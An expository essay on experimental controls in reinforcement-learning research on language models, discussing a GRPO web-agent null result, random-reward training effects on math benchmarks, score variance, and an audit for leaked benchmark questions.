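In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) report a null result for a method that is supposed to improve performance, unlike the rounding differences Ootani studied, which nobody expected to help a network learn. They trained an agent, a language model that operates web pages, with reinforcement learning, and in 18 runs its success rate did not credibly rise. A fault in the training program could have caused this, so as a positive control they ran the same program on other tasks, where the best run raised the success rate from 20% to 42%.

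"Success rate" here means the share of attempted tasks that one trained agent completes.

### How GRPO learns from a group of attempts

The agent is a roughly 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads text and images. It works on MiniWoB, a collection of small web tasks such as choosing from a menu or filling in a field. At each step it reads a text version of the page and takes one action, such as a click. At the end of each attempt, or episode, a program checks whether the agent completed the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent had already learned to imitate examples through supervised training.

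Gan and colleagues then applied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The agent attempts the same task several times. Its attempts differ because it samples, meaning that it picks each action at random according to the probabilities it assigns. If attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is the reward minus the group mean:

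$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Training makes actions more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

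The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would turn +0.75 and −0.25 into +1.73 and −0.58. Following *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Gan and colleagues leave out this step because it biases training towards very easy and very hard questions.

A group of attempts provides no training signal when all of them have the same outcome. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that if each of $G$ attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when $p = 0.5$ but 66% when $p = 0.05$. Across a large collection of mathematics problems with known solve rates, they calculate that it would happen in 44% of groups of eight. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards such groups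 and samples more until the batch is full.

In an extreme case, training cannot start. *Priced, not passed* (2026) describes an effort to train an accounting agent with a similar method, using groups of four attempts. All the attempts in a group had the same outcome, with or without earlier supervised training, and even with more random sampling. That failure is not evidence of how well the method works when it has a usable reward.

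Gan and colleagues' null result is probably of a different kind. On their original tasks, 32% to 38% of sampled attempts succeeded. If the rate were 35% on every page, the attempts would all succeed or all fail in only about 3% of groups of eight. Real pages vary in difficulty, which raises that figure, but many groups must still have contained both successes and failures.

### Eighteen runs without an improvement

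Gan and colleagues scored each agent on 11 tasks with five task seeds each, for a total of 55 episodes. They used greedy decoding, in which the agent always takes its most likely action. The task seed fixes the details of the page, so a greedy agent gets the same result every time it attempts the same page. After supervised training alone, the agent completed 27 of the 55 episodes (49.1%).

The 18 runs varied the learning rate, the training seed, the starting model, a cap on the size of each update, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The two best runs completed 29 episodes (52.7%), a gain of 3.6 points. One has a McNemar p-value of 0.50, which implies that only two episodes changed and both became successes. The other has a p-value of 0.69, which implies that four episodes became successes and two became failures. With so few changed episodes, a p-value of 0.50 is weak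 evidence about whether the improvement is real.

Gan and colleagues rely more on a bootstrap interval, and call a difference credible only if its 95% interval excludes zero. Episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the bootstrap resamples whole tasks. It draws 11 tasks at random from the original 11, allowing repeats, recalculates the difference between the two agents, and does this many times. For the run with two gains, the interval is 0 to 10.9 points, which is what the method would give if both gains came on one task. About 35% of the draws would omit that task and show no difference, and the upper end would come from draws that include it three times, giving $3 \times 2/55 = 10.9$ points.

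An interval this wide does not rule out a useful improvement, so Gan and colleagues tested their strongest configurations on 25 task seeds (275 episodes) and then ran equivalence tests. The supervised agent scored 44.7% on these episodes.

No statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, but researchers can test whether it is too small to matter. Gan and colleagues used a margin of five points. One test checks whether the data rule out a true gain of five points or more, and another checks whether they rule out a loss that large. If both succeed at the 0.05 level, which is the same as the 90% interval lying entirely between −5 and +5, the agents count as equivalent. Researchers have to fix the margin beforehand, as *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (2026) stresses, since a wide enough margin will make almost any two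 agents count as equivalent.

Four of the five configurations passed the equivalence test. Their intervals reached at most 4.1 points above the baseline and 2.7 below it, and one agent matched the baseline on every episode. This is much better evidence of equivalence than a large p-value, but it applies only to these particular agents. Gan and colleagues report that nine of the 18 runs left the agent's behavior essentially unchanged, and an agent that training has barely changed will easily pass the test.

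The fifth configuration gained 5.1 points, or 14 episodes in 275, with a McNemar p-value of 0.001. The 90% interval for the gain ran from 0 to 15 points, so the result established neither a credible improvement over the baseline nor equivalence to it. Gan and colleagues repeated the training with six seeds and scored the agents on the original 55 episodes. The agents' success rates ranged from 45.5% to 52.7% and averaged 49.7%, almost exactly the baseline. They conclude that the gain was due to a lucky training seed. That seems right about the training recipe, but the lucky agent may still be better at these tasks, just as one controller from *Reverse to Advance* may be better than another trained the same way.

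The null result is weaker for the other versions of the agent. With screenshots instead of text and a model of about 8 billion parameters, the best run gained 9.1 points ($p = 0.062$). Five episodes changed outcome, all from failure to success, which is the strongest result five changed pairs can give. Only one training run produced this gain, so it may also be luck.

Higher learning rates clearly made the agent worse. At $1\times10^{-5}$, success on the 55 episodes fell to 33.3%, a credible loss of 15 points. At $2\times10^{-5}$ it fell to zero, and 98% of the episodes failed because the agent's output was not a valid action. These losses show that training changed the agent and that the scoring detected it. But a program that accidentally rewarded failure would also have made the agent worse, so Gan and colleagues still needed a case in which the agent should improve.

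### The control on ten other tasks

Gan and colleagues measured the supervised agent's success on all 119 MiniWoB tasks, once with greedy decoding and once with sampling. They define a task's headroom as

$$\Delta_{\text{head}} = SR_{\text{sample}} - SR_{\text{greedy}}$$

where $SR$ is the success rate. They then chose ten tasks with positive headroom. In one, the agent has to draw a line. It never succeeded with greedy decoding but succeeded in 58% of sampled attempts. In another, which involves an autocomplete field, sampling raised success from 20% to 46%.

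The known effect in this control is that reinforcement learning improves a model on tasks it already solves some of the time. Suppose that on some page the agent clicks the right button with probability 0.3 and a wrong one with probability 0.7. Greedy decoding always fails there, but about 94% of groups of eight sampled attempts contain at least one success. GRPO makes the right click more likely each time it trains on such a group, and once the probability passes 0.5, greedy decoding succeeds.

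Gan and colleagues trained agents on the ten tasks at three learning rates, with two training seeds each, and scored every agent on 50 episodes. The supervised baseline scored 20%, and the six trained agents scored 14%, 32%, 34%, 38%, 38% and 42%. The best agent gained 22 points over the baseline, with an interval of 8 to 40 points and $p = 0.007$. These figures imply that it succeeded on 13 episodes that the baseline failed and failed on two that the baseline completed.

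The headline figure comes from the best of six runs, so it probably overstates the recipe's effect. The six runs average 33%, a gain of 13 points. But choosing the best run does not account for the improvement. Multiplying that run's p-value by six, a simple and strict correction for the choice, gives about 0.044. Another run gained nine episodes and lost none ($p = 0.004$).

A significant gain on one set of tasks and a non-significant one on another do not by themselves show that the two sets differ. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this inference very common but incorrect, and recommend comparing the two effects directly. The learning rates that Gan and colleagues used on both sets make a rough comparison possible:

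| Learning rate | Change on the 11 original tasks, in points | Change on the ten control tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | +0.6 (average of six runs) | +12 and +18 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0 | +14 and +22 |
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | −15 (three runs pooled) | −6 and +18 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | −49 (two runs pooled) | Not tried |

The agent did better on the control tasks at every learning rate, so the difference does not depend on comparing the best run from each set. The first row also rules out the explanation that the learning rate was too low for the agent to learn, because a rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ produced a large gain on the control tasks while leaving the agent's behavior on the original tasks almost unchanged.

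Because five of six runs improved, it is unlikely that the rewards failed to reach the optimizer or that the program reversed their sign. The control does not show that the program gave the right reward on the original tasks, since each task has its own check for success. A higher score also does not prove that the agent learned from correct rewards, because random rewards can sometimes raise a model's score too. Like Ootani's weight-decay control, this one has an effect much larger than the few points at issue in the null result.

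### Choosing control tasks by a noisy measurement

Gan and colleagues selected the ten tasks partly because greedy decoding did badly on them. The greedy rates they list are all multiples of 20%, as five task seeds would give. With so few episodes, a task can show a low greedy rate by bad luck. Suppose that greedy decoding and sampling both succeed on 40% of a task's possible pages, so that its true headroom is zero. In five random pages, greedy decoding succeeds at most once with probability

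$$0.6^5 + 5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6^4 \approx 0.34$$

A third of such tasks would therefore seem to have a headroom of 20 points or more, if the sampled rate were measured accurately.

When researchers select cases because a measurement was extreme, the next measurement of those cases tends to be less extreme, an effect called regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) gives the example of students with extremely high midterm scores, who on average score less extremely on the final exam, even though they are no less able. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe the same problem in studies of neurons. If researchers select the neurons that fired least before a treatment, those neurons tend to fire more afterwards, even if the treatment does nothing.

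Scoring both the baseline and the trained agents on new episodes would keep selection from biasing the control, but Gan and colleagues do not say whether they did this. Their formula for headroom averages over "evaluation seeds", which suggests they may have used the same five task seeds for selection and scoring.

Luck can affect the score even when a greedy agent always gets the same result on the same page. An unchanged agent would score 20% again, but any training disturbs the agent, turning some failures into successes and some successes into failures. A set of tasks chosen for low greedy success has more failures than successes to change, so these disturbances can raise the score.

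Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, provides a clear example. He trained a language model to predict what short computer programs print, and tested it on 889 programs that the untrained model had failed to predict in four sampled attempts. With greedy decoding, the untrained model got 12 right. After one round of training, four versions of the model got between 92 and 131 right. Schröder then drew a new exam of 2,340 programs without regard to what the model could answer. On this exam, the same round of training raised accuracy only from 8.3% to 8.7%. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on the programs that the untrained model had missed and fell by 37 points on those it had answered. Noise in the scoring was not to blame, because two tests of the untrained model agreed on every item. (Later rounds did produce real gains, to 16.7% on the new exam.)

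Regression to the mean probably does not explain the whole gain in Gan and colleagues' control. It can affect the success rate only through episodes whose outcome changes, and at the lowest learning rate their best run on the original tasks changed two of 55 outcomes. At the same learning rate, one run on the control tasks changed nine of 50, all for the better. Outcomes may change more easily on the control tasks, where the agent was often close to choosing correctly. But an agent that draws the line in 58% of sampled attempts can clearly do the task, and GRPO should be able to make that behavior more likely.

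As a remedy, Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend selecting cases on one part of the data and testing them on another. MiniWoB allows this because it can generate new pages from new task seeds. Rescoring the supervised agent and the six trained agents on 20 new seeds per task would take only 1,400 episodes and no further training.

### Does headroom explain the null?

Besides using the control to check their program, Gan and colleagues conclude that GRPO helps only when sampling succeeds more often than greedy decoding. They suggest measuring this difference, called headroom, before spending money on training. On the original tasks, greedy decoding succeeded 49% of the time and sampling 32% to 38%, so headroom was negative. On the control tasks, headroom was positive and the agent improved.

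The control cannot establish this rule, because every control task had positive headroom and the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways. The baseline success rate on the control tasks was 20%, which left 40 failures in 50 episodes for training to correct. The supervised training may also have prepared the agent less well for these tasks. Either difference could have made improvement easier.

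The original tasks provide some evidence against the idea that a low baseline is enough. Gan and colleagues describe them as tasks that the agent had largely mastered, but its success rate was between 20% and 80% on seven of the 11. On these seven tasks, the supervised agent completed 13 of 35 episodes (37.1%) and the best trained agent completed 15 (42.9%). The null result is therefore not simply due to a lack of failures to correct. But with only 35 episodes, the Wilson interval for 15 successes runs from 28% to 59%, so a substantial improvement could have gone undetected. The result also supports the headroom explanation only if sampling did worse than greedy decoding on these seven tasks, and the sampled rate of 32% to 38% is for all the original tasks together.

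The reasoning behind the rule also has a problem, because average headroom can be negative even when GRPO has much to learn from. For example, a task might have ten pages. Greedy decoding succeeds on five of them, where sampling succeeds half the time, and fails on the other five, where sampling succeeds 20% of the time. Greedy success is then 50% and sampled success 35%, close to the figures for the original tasks, and headroom is −15 points. Yet on each page where greedy decoding fails, 83% of groups of eight contain at least one success, which GRPO could use to improve the greedy agent. Headroom is negative only because it also counts the sampling failures on pages that the greedy agent already solves.

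The share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts does not have this flaw. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, both this share and the model's error on held-out reasoning examples predicted performance after reinforcement learning better than the score after supervised training alone did. For the imaginary task above, eight attempts per page would solve about 91% of the pages at least once, so this measure would indicate a large possible gain where headroom indicates none.

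A second control set would test the rule more directly. Gan and colleagues could use their existing measurements of all 119 tasks to choose ten on which greedy success is again about 20% but sampling does no better. GRPO should help on these tasks if its effect depends on the low baseline, but not if it depends on headroom.

Gan and colleagues could also run a positive control on the original tasks by measuring sampled success after training. GRPO trains the agent to succeed when it samples, but they scored the trained agents only with greedy decoding. If sampled success had risen from 35% to 49% while greedy success stayed at 49%, the agent would have become more reliable when sampling, and the reported null result for greedy decoding would still hold.

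Reinforcement learning did improve another small web agent with a similar starting score. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to Llama 3.1 8B, a different language model, after supervised training. They used 30 tasks from MiniWoB++, a related benchmark. The success rate rose from 55.2% to 67.2% on new versions of the training tasks and from 56.7% to 63.3% on tasks absent from training. These figures are optimistic because the researchers selected runs and checkpoints that performed well, but they selected the supervised runs in a similar way.

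Vattikonda and colleagues also tested 1,370 combinations of settings and found that sampling temperature consistently mattered. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely actions, and a low temperature of 0.25 worked best. As temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding and headroom shrinks to zero on every task. The negative headroom on Gan and colleagues' original tasks may therefore depend partly on the temperature they chose. Repeating the training on those 11 tasks at several temperatures would show whether the agent had reached its limit or had been learning from attempts that were too random.

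## When random rewards raise the score too

Gan and colleagues' positive control did not show that their web agent had learned from the rewards, because further training might raise the score whatever the rewards were. Testing this requires a negative control, such as the same training with random rewards. When researchers tried this on mathematics problems, one model improved almost as much as it did with correct rewards.

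### Five rewards for one model

A program can check answers to mathematics problems, as one did for the web tasks, and reward only the correct ones. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Many groups have used it to raise models' mathematics scores, so it can serve as the known effect in a positive control.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter math model. They used GRPO, which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem, and changed only the reward rule. They then tested the model on MATH-500, a 500-problem benchmark on which it had scored 49.4% before training.

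| What earned a reward | Score after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gives | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Chance alone, for half of all attempts | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box, right or wrong | 63.2% | 13.8 |

The random reward is a negative control because it contains no information about the answers. It is as likely to discourage a correct attempt as to encourage it, so the effects should cancel out and the score should stay about the same.

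Varying the chance of a reward made little difference in the end. With a chance of one in a thousand, only about one in 63 groups of 16 attempts contains any reward, yet the score eventually rose. When no attempt could earn a reward, GRPO did not change the weights and the score stayed the same, so this second negative control passed. It shows that the gain came from changes to the weights and not from drift in the scoring.

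Other model families gave different results. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved with correct rewards and majority votes. Random and deliberately wrong rewards left it no better or made it worse, so both controls would have passed in a study that used only Llama.

### What the correct-reward arm would have suggested

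Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29 points (first row of the table), but random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, raised it by 21. Subtraction leaves 7.7 points for the information about correctness, though a reader who saw only the first row would probably attribute all 29 points to it. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 to 13 points. This interval accounts for chance in which 500 problems are in the test, but not for variation between training runs.

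The subtraction also assumes that, apart from the extra information in correct rewards, both rewards raise the score in the same way. Shao and colleagues found signs that they do not. With random rewards, the model wrote more and more of its solutions as code. With correct rewards, it did so at first, then gradually returned to words as it got better at solving problems that way. Correctness may therefore account for more than 7.7 points of the gain.

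The problem is worse for someone testing a new kind of reward. One published method, which trains the model on a single problem with its correct answer, gained 26.0 points in the same set-up. This looks like a success next to the positive control's gain of 29.1 points, but is much less impressive next to the 21.4 points gained with random rewards. Shao and colleagues tested ten models with this method and another that rewards majority votes. Both worked well on the Qwen models and often did nothing for the others.

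A positive control can't show that an improvement requires the ingredient under test, and here most of it did not.

### A starting score that was too low

Part of the gain probably came from how Shao and colleagues measured the untrained model. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, scored many models under one standard procedure. They put the same untrained model at 64.3% on MATH-500, about 15 points higher than Shao and colleagues did. Measured from 64.3%, the gain is 6.5 points with random rewards and 14.2 with correct rewards. These figures are rough because they combine scores from two procedures.

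The untrained model's score depends heavily on the prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that putting each question in the official chat format sharply lowered the model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without that format. Shao and colleagues themselves report that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise the starting score considerably.

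Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized scores for the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were too low. In some cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when measured properly.

If a model scores too low before training because it struggles with the test's format, the known effect in a positive control looks larger, so the control would not reveal the mistake. A random-reward arm can reveal it, because training may teach the model to handle the format even when the rewards are random.

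### Habits and clipping

Better formatting doesn't explain why random rewards would favor useful behavior. Shao and colleagues looked for habits the model had before this training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Its accuracy was 60.9% when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. After training with random rewards, it eventually wrote code 95.6% of the time.

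If the accuracy of each kind of solution had stayed the same, this change would have raised the overall score to

$$0.956 \times 60.9 + 0.044 \times 28.0 \approx 59.5\%$$

or about 10 points above the start. That is roughly half of the observed gain, and the estimate assumes that code helps equally on problems the model used to solve in words.

Shao and colleagues tested the effect of Python by making every solution begin with a sentence announcing its use. This raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, which may be why strengthening existing habits helps one model and not another. They also ran training that gave no reward to solutions containing Python. The reward for boxed answers then no longer raised the score, but the reward for wrong answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500. Using code is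 therefore one of several useful habits, which also include less repetition.

Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening of habits under random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of training can move each token's probability. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, positive feedback no longer raises it, but negative feedback still lowers it. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible. Training therefore pushes rare tokens back down when they rise by chance but never does this to very common ones, so the model increasingly favors what it already does.

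When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved the score, although some seeds still did well. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite with the same model and similar settings. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that it contributed at most one-seventeenth as much to the updates as the rest did.

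That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because random updates largely cancel over hundreds of steps while a small, consistent bias adds up. But if a model can improve without clipping, clipping can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues still present clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision of their paper.

### Questions the model may have seen

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's original training data included the test questions. They gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

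Wu and colleagues checked whether Qwen is just good at guessing how mathematics problems continue. As a negative control for the memory test, they used LiveMathBench, a set of problems newer than the model. Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2% of them correctly, so the control passed.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them with each kind of reward. On the other 300, correct rewards raised the score steadily, random rewards gave small and unstable changes at best, and rewarding errors made the score collapse. The null result for random rewards is more convincing because correct rewards worked in the same experiment, which shows that the experiment had assay sensitivity. They conclude that random rewards had mostly helped the model recall answers.

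The results on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, fit this account. Shao and colleagues report that random rewards raised the model's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, which were written after the model's training data ended, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. But each year's two exams have only 30 questions in total, so 4.5 points is little more than one question.

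An arithmetic test cannot fully establish whether random rewards raise a score by drawing out memorized answers or by reinforcing habits such as writing code or avoiding repetition. Those habits might help with competition problems but do little for a long chain of sums. In that case, random rewards would not raise the score on the new expressions even if the model had never seen a MATH-500 question.

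### New problems and lucky runs

Chen and colleagues proposed a further explanation, that random rewards do less harm to a strong model. Suppose that $n_c$ of $G$ attempts at a problem are correct. They define the damage as the encouragement that correct attempts lose when random rewards replace accurate ones, and show that on average it is

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 attempts, the damage is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if either two or 14 are, so by this measure a very weak model is as safe as a strong one. The formula also equals the total encouragement that accurate rewards would have given. It measures what random rewards fail to provide, but does not identify where an improvement could come from.

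A Llama model that had learned from a stronger system's outputs improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the effect is not unique to Qwen. However, Chen and colleagues note that both the original Llama model and the stronger system showed signs of having seen MATH-500, so memorization could still explain the improvement.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on both points in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one saved at the end of general training and the other slightly later, after some training on more carefully chosen data. They then trained both versions on the same stored answers to newly generated arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards. They used two sets of answers, one from each version, and did 16 runs for each combination of version and answer set.

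| Source of the stored answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version | Best final score, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version started at 13.5%. It gained more than the earlier version even when both were trained on the same right and wrong answers with the same rewards, so the number of wrongly rewarded answers cannot explain the difference. Something about the later version made it more responsive to training.

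Large gains were rare, which the averages don't show. In the first row, the 16 runs gained an average of 4.5 points, or 72 in total. The best run alone gained 66.5, so the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. Anyone who had tried one or two seeds would most likely have reported that random rewards do nothing. This might also be why Wu and colleagues saw no reliable gain on their arithmetic tasks, although they used a different model.

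In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens, so there was no problem to solve or remember. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%.

Random rewards can raise a score even when the model has not seen the questions, and the size of the effect depends on the starting model and the prompt. It is still unclear how much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 came from memory and what role clipping played. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, also treats the question as open, because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

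### How far scores move on their own

Random rewards are only one way to get a higher score without better reasoning. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that determines which answers a model samples. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, scores varied by up to 15 points. Changing the sampling temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8.

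Many published gains are no larger than this. OpenRS, a set of small models trained with reinforcement learning, had originally reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. Under the standard procedure, its three versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from.

MATH-500 is much steadier because it has more questions. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a standard deviation of 0.5 points over three seeds, so sampling luck can't explain a gain of 21 points or the difference between 49.4% and 64.3%. That difference must come from the settings.

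Repeating the test does not show how much scores vary between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks trying to find out why accuracy was not improving. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect they had been trying to attribute to the data or training recipe. It is also as large as the difference between correct and random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, though the two studies used different tests and models.

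### A random-reward arm that stayed flat

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a clearer effect when they measured how often their model left out the requested final answer line, rather than its accuracy. After supervised training, the model omitted the line in about 24% of its responses. In a preregistered experiment, they used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to cut this rate to 2.5%. Random rewards did not change it.

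The model already wrote the line correctly three times out of four, and random rewards can strengthen a common habit, so any further training might have fixed the format. Comparing the two arms rules this out and gives good evidence that the model learned from the content of the reward.

The fault rate ranged from 3% to 41% across the three runs above, depending on the seed of the supervised training, so the size of the repair may not carry over to another starting model. Large gains from random rewards can also be rare, so a random-reward arm that shows no gain is more convincing when it covers more seeds.

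### Setting the starting probability

Correct rewards can also fail to raise a score, which matters to anyone using them as a positive control. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, studied this by controlling how likely a model was to produce the right answer before reinforcement learning began. The task was to write one particular film quotation. They used supervised training to make the quotation more likely in one copy of a model and almost impossible in another, then rewarded each copy only for writing it in full.

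The first copy learned the quotation quickly. The second never wrote it, so it never earned a reward and never learned. Among unmodified models, one that wrote the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned it after about 40 steps without progress, and one that wrote it about 0.5% of the time failed to learn it. These two models also differ in size, so the starting rate needed for learning is less certain than the result for the altered copies. A reward that gave partial credit for similar text allowed learning even from a negligible starting probability.

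So if this positive control fails on a task that the model almost never gets right, the program may still be working perfectly.

Clay and colleagues also found that random rewards can do harm. Training on 100 mathematics problems could improve a model that was already likely to answer them correctly, whereas training on 10,000 varied prompts made its output more random and its abilities worse. (The two sets differ in size as well as variety, so either could be responsible.)

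Random rewards can change the score themselves, which complicates their use as a negative control. If they lower it, a new reward that has no effect will look useful by comparison, so researchers also need to report the untrained model's score, measured with a suitable prompt. A closer control would take the rewards the program gave and shuffle them among the attempts at each problem. This would keep the number of rewards per group the same as in the real training and remove only their connection with correct answers.

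## Effects planted in the training data

Wu and colleagues could not look up whether Qwen had trained on the MATH-500 questions, so they inferred it from how well the model completed them. Researchers who train a model themselves can add test questions to its training data and check whether their method detects them. This planted effect works much like the artificial pulses that Weber's critics put into their bars. The researchers know which questions the model trained on and how many times. If they choose the added questions at random, the questions left out serve as a negative control.

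### An audit for leaked questions

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, describe an audit for leaked benchmark questions that needs only a record of which answers were right. It relies on the idea that a model that has memorized a question should do better on the published wording than on a rewritten version with the same numbers and answer. The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor draws a sample of published questions. Opoku and Banahene drew 200 from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test.

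2. The auditor prepares two new versions of each question. "Tom buys 3 pens at $2 each" might become "Priya pays $2 apiece for 3 mugs". For ARC, Opoku and Banahene reworded the question but kept the four options word for word.

3. The model answers all three versions. With $Y = 1$ for a right answer and $Y = 0$ for a wrong one, the advantage of the published wording on question $i$ is
$$D_i = Y_{i,\text{public}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Y_{i,\text{new 1}} + Y_{i,\text{new 2}}\right)$$
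The audit averages this over all the questions.

4. The auditor does the same with a private control bank, a set of new questions that nobody has published. No model can have memorized them, so any advantage of the first version over its rewrites must come from the rewriting or from chance. This negative control is necessary because rewriting can make a question harder. Opoku and Banahene cite a study by Xiao and Cheng in which models that had not trained on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text, still scored about 21 points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases.

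5. The auditor subtracts the control bank's gap, with an allowance $\rho$ in case rewriting affects the two sets of questions differently. If the advantage lies between $L_\Delta$ and $U_\Delta$ and the control gap between $L_C$ and $U_C$, the part due to earlier exposure lies between
$$L_\Delta - U_C - \rho \quad\text{and}\quad U_\Delta - L_C + \rho$$

The auditor reports signs of contamination only if this sensitivity interval and the plain interval for the advantage both exclude zero. Suppose the advantage is between 5 and 15 points, the control gap is between −8 and 8, and the allowance is 2 points, the main value that Opoku and Banahene used. The sensitivity interval then runs from −5 to 25 points, so the auditor makes no claim even though the plain interval excludes zero.

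Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on both benchmarks, and none of the ten results met the rule.

### How often the audit detects an advantage

To find out what these null results could have missed, Opoku and Banahene first planted effects in the recorded answers. They picked questions that a model had answered equally well in every version, and changed the record so that only the answer to the published wording was right. They repeated this for thousands of simulated audits of 200 questions.

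| Planted advantage | GSM8K, plain interval | GSM8K, full rule | ARC, plain interval | ARC, full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 53% | 0% | 84% | 2% |
| 10 points | 96% | 5% | 100% | 11% |
| 15 points | 100% | 23% | 100% | 34% |
| 20 points | 100% | 58% | 100% | 64% |

The full rule detects so little partly because the control banks are small, with 60 arithmetic questions and 40 science questions. With 800 audited questions and 200 control questions, it would detect a 10-point advantage in 58% of GSM8K audits. In return for its low detection rate, the rule gave a false positive in at most 0.4% of audits with no planted advantage.

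These simulations assume that a leaked question helps the model only on the leaked wording. Testing that assumption requires training a model on the questions.

### Four models trained on the test

Opoku and Banahene further trained four models, each from a different developer and with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples for three epochs. The examples included the published wording of 100 of the 200 audited GSM8K questions, chosen at random, but none of the rewrites.

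Further training can change a model's accuracy on every question, so Opoku and Banahene compared the change on the leaked questions with the change on the other 100. In the first run of Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on the leaked wording rose from 46% to 61%, while accuracy on the unleaked questions fell from 49% to 40%. The estimated effect of the leak is therefore $15 - (-9) = 24$ points. The same calculation for the rewrites, which the model had never seen, gives 17.5 points. The audit measures only the difference between these two estimates, 6.5 points.

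The other models also improved on the rewrites. The table gives averages over four runs per model, in percentage points.

| Model | Effect on the leaked wording | Effect on unseen rewrites | Difference, which the audit measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +24.3 | +15.4 | +8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +12.5 | +4.0 | +8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +46.0 | +36.1 | +9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | +18.0 | +21.3 | −3.3 |
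| All four | +25.2 | +19.2 | +6.0 |

About three-quarters of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%) carried over to the rewrites, where the audit cannot detect it. A leak worth 25 points therefore produced an advantage of only about 6. In simulations, the full rule almost never detects an advantage of that size, and it did not flag the contaminated Qwen model when Opoku and Banahene audited it. On StableLM, the audit would have found a small difference in the wrong direction.

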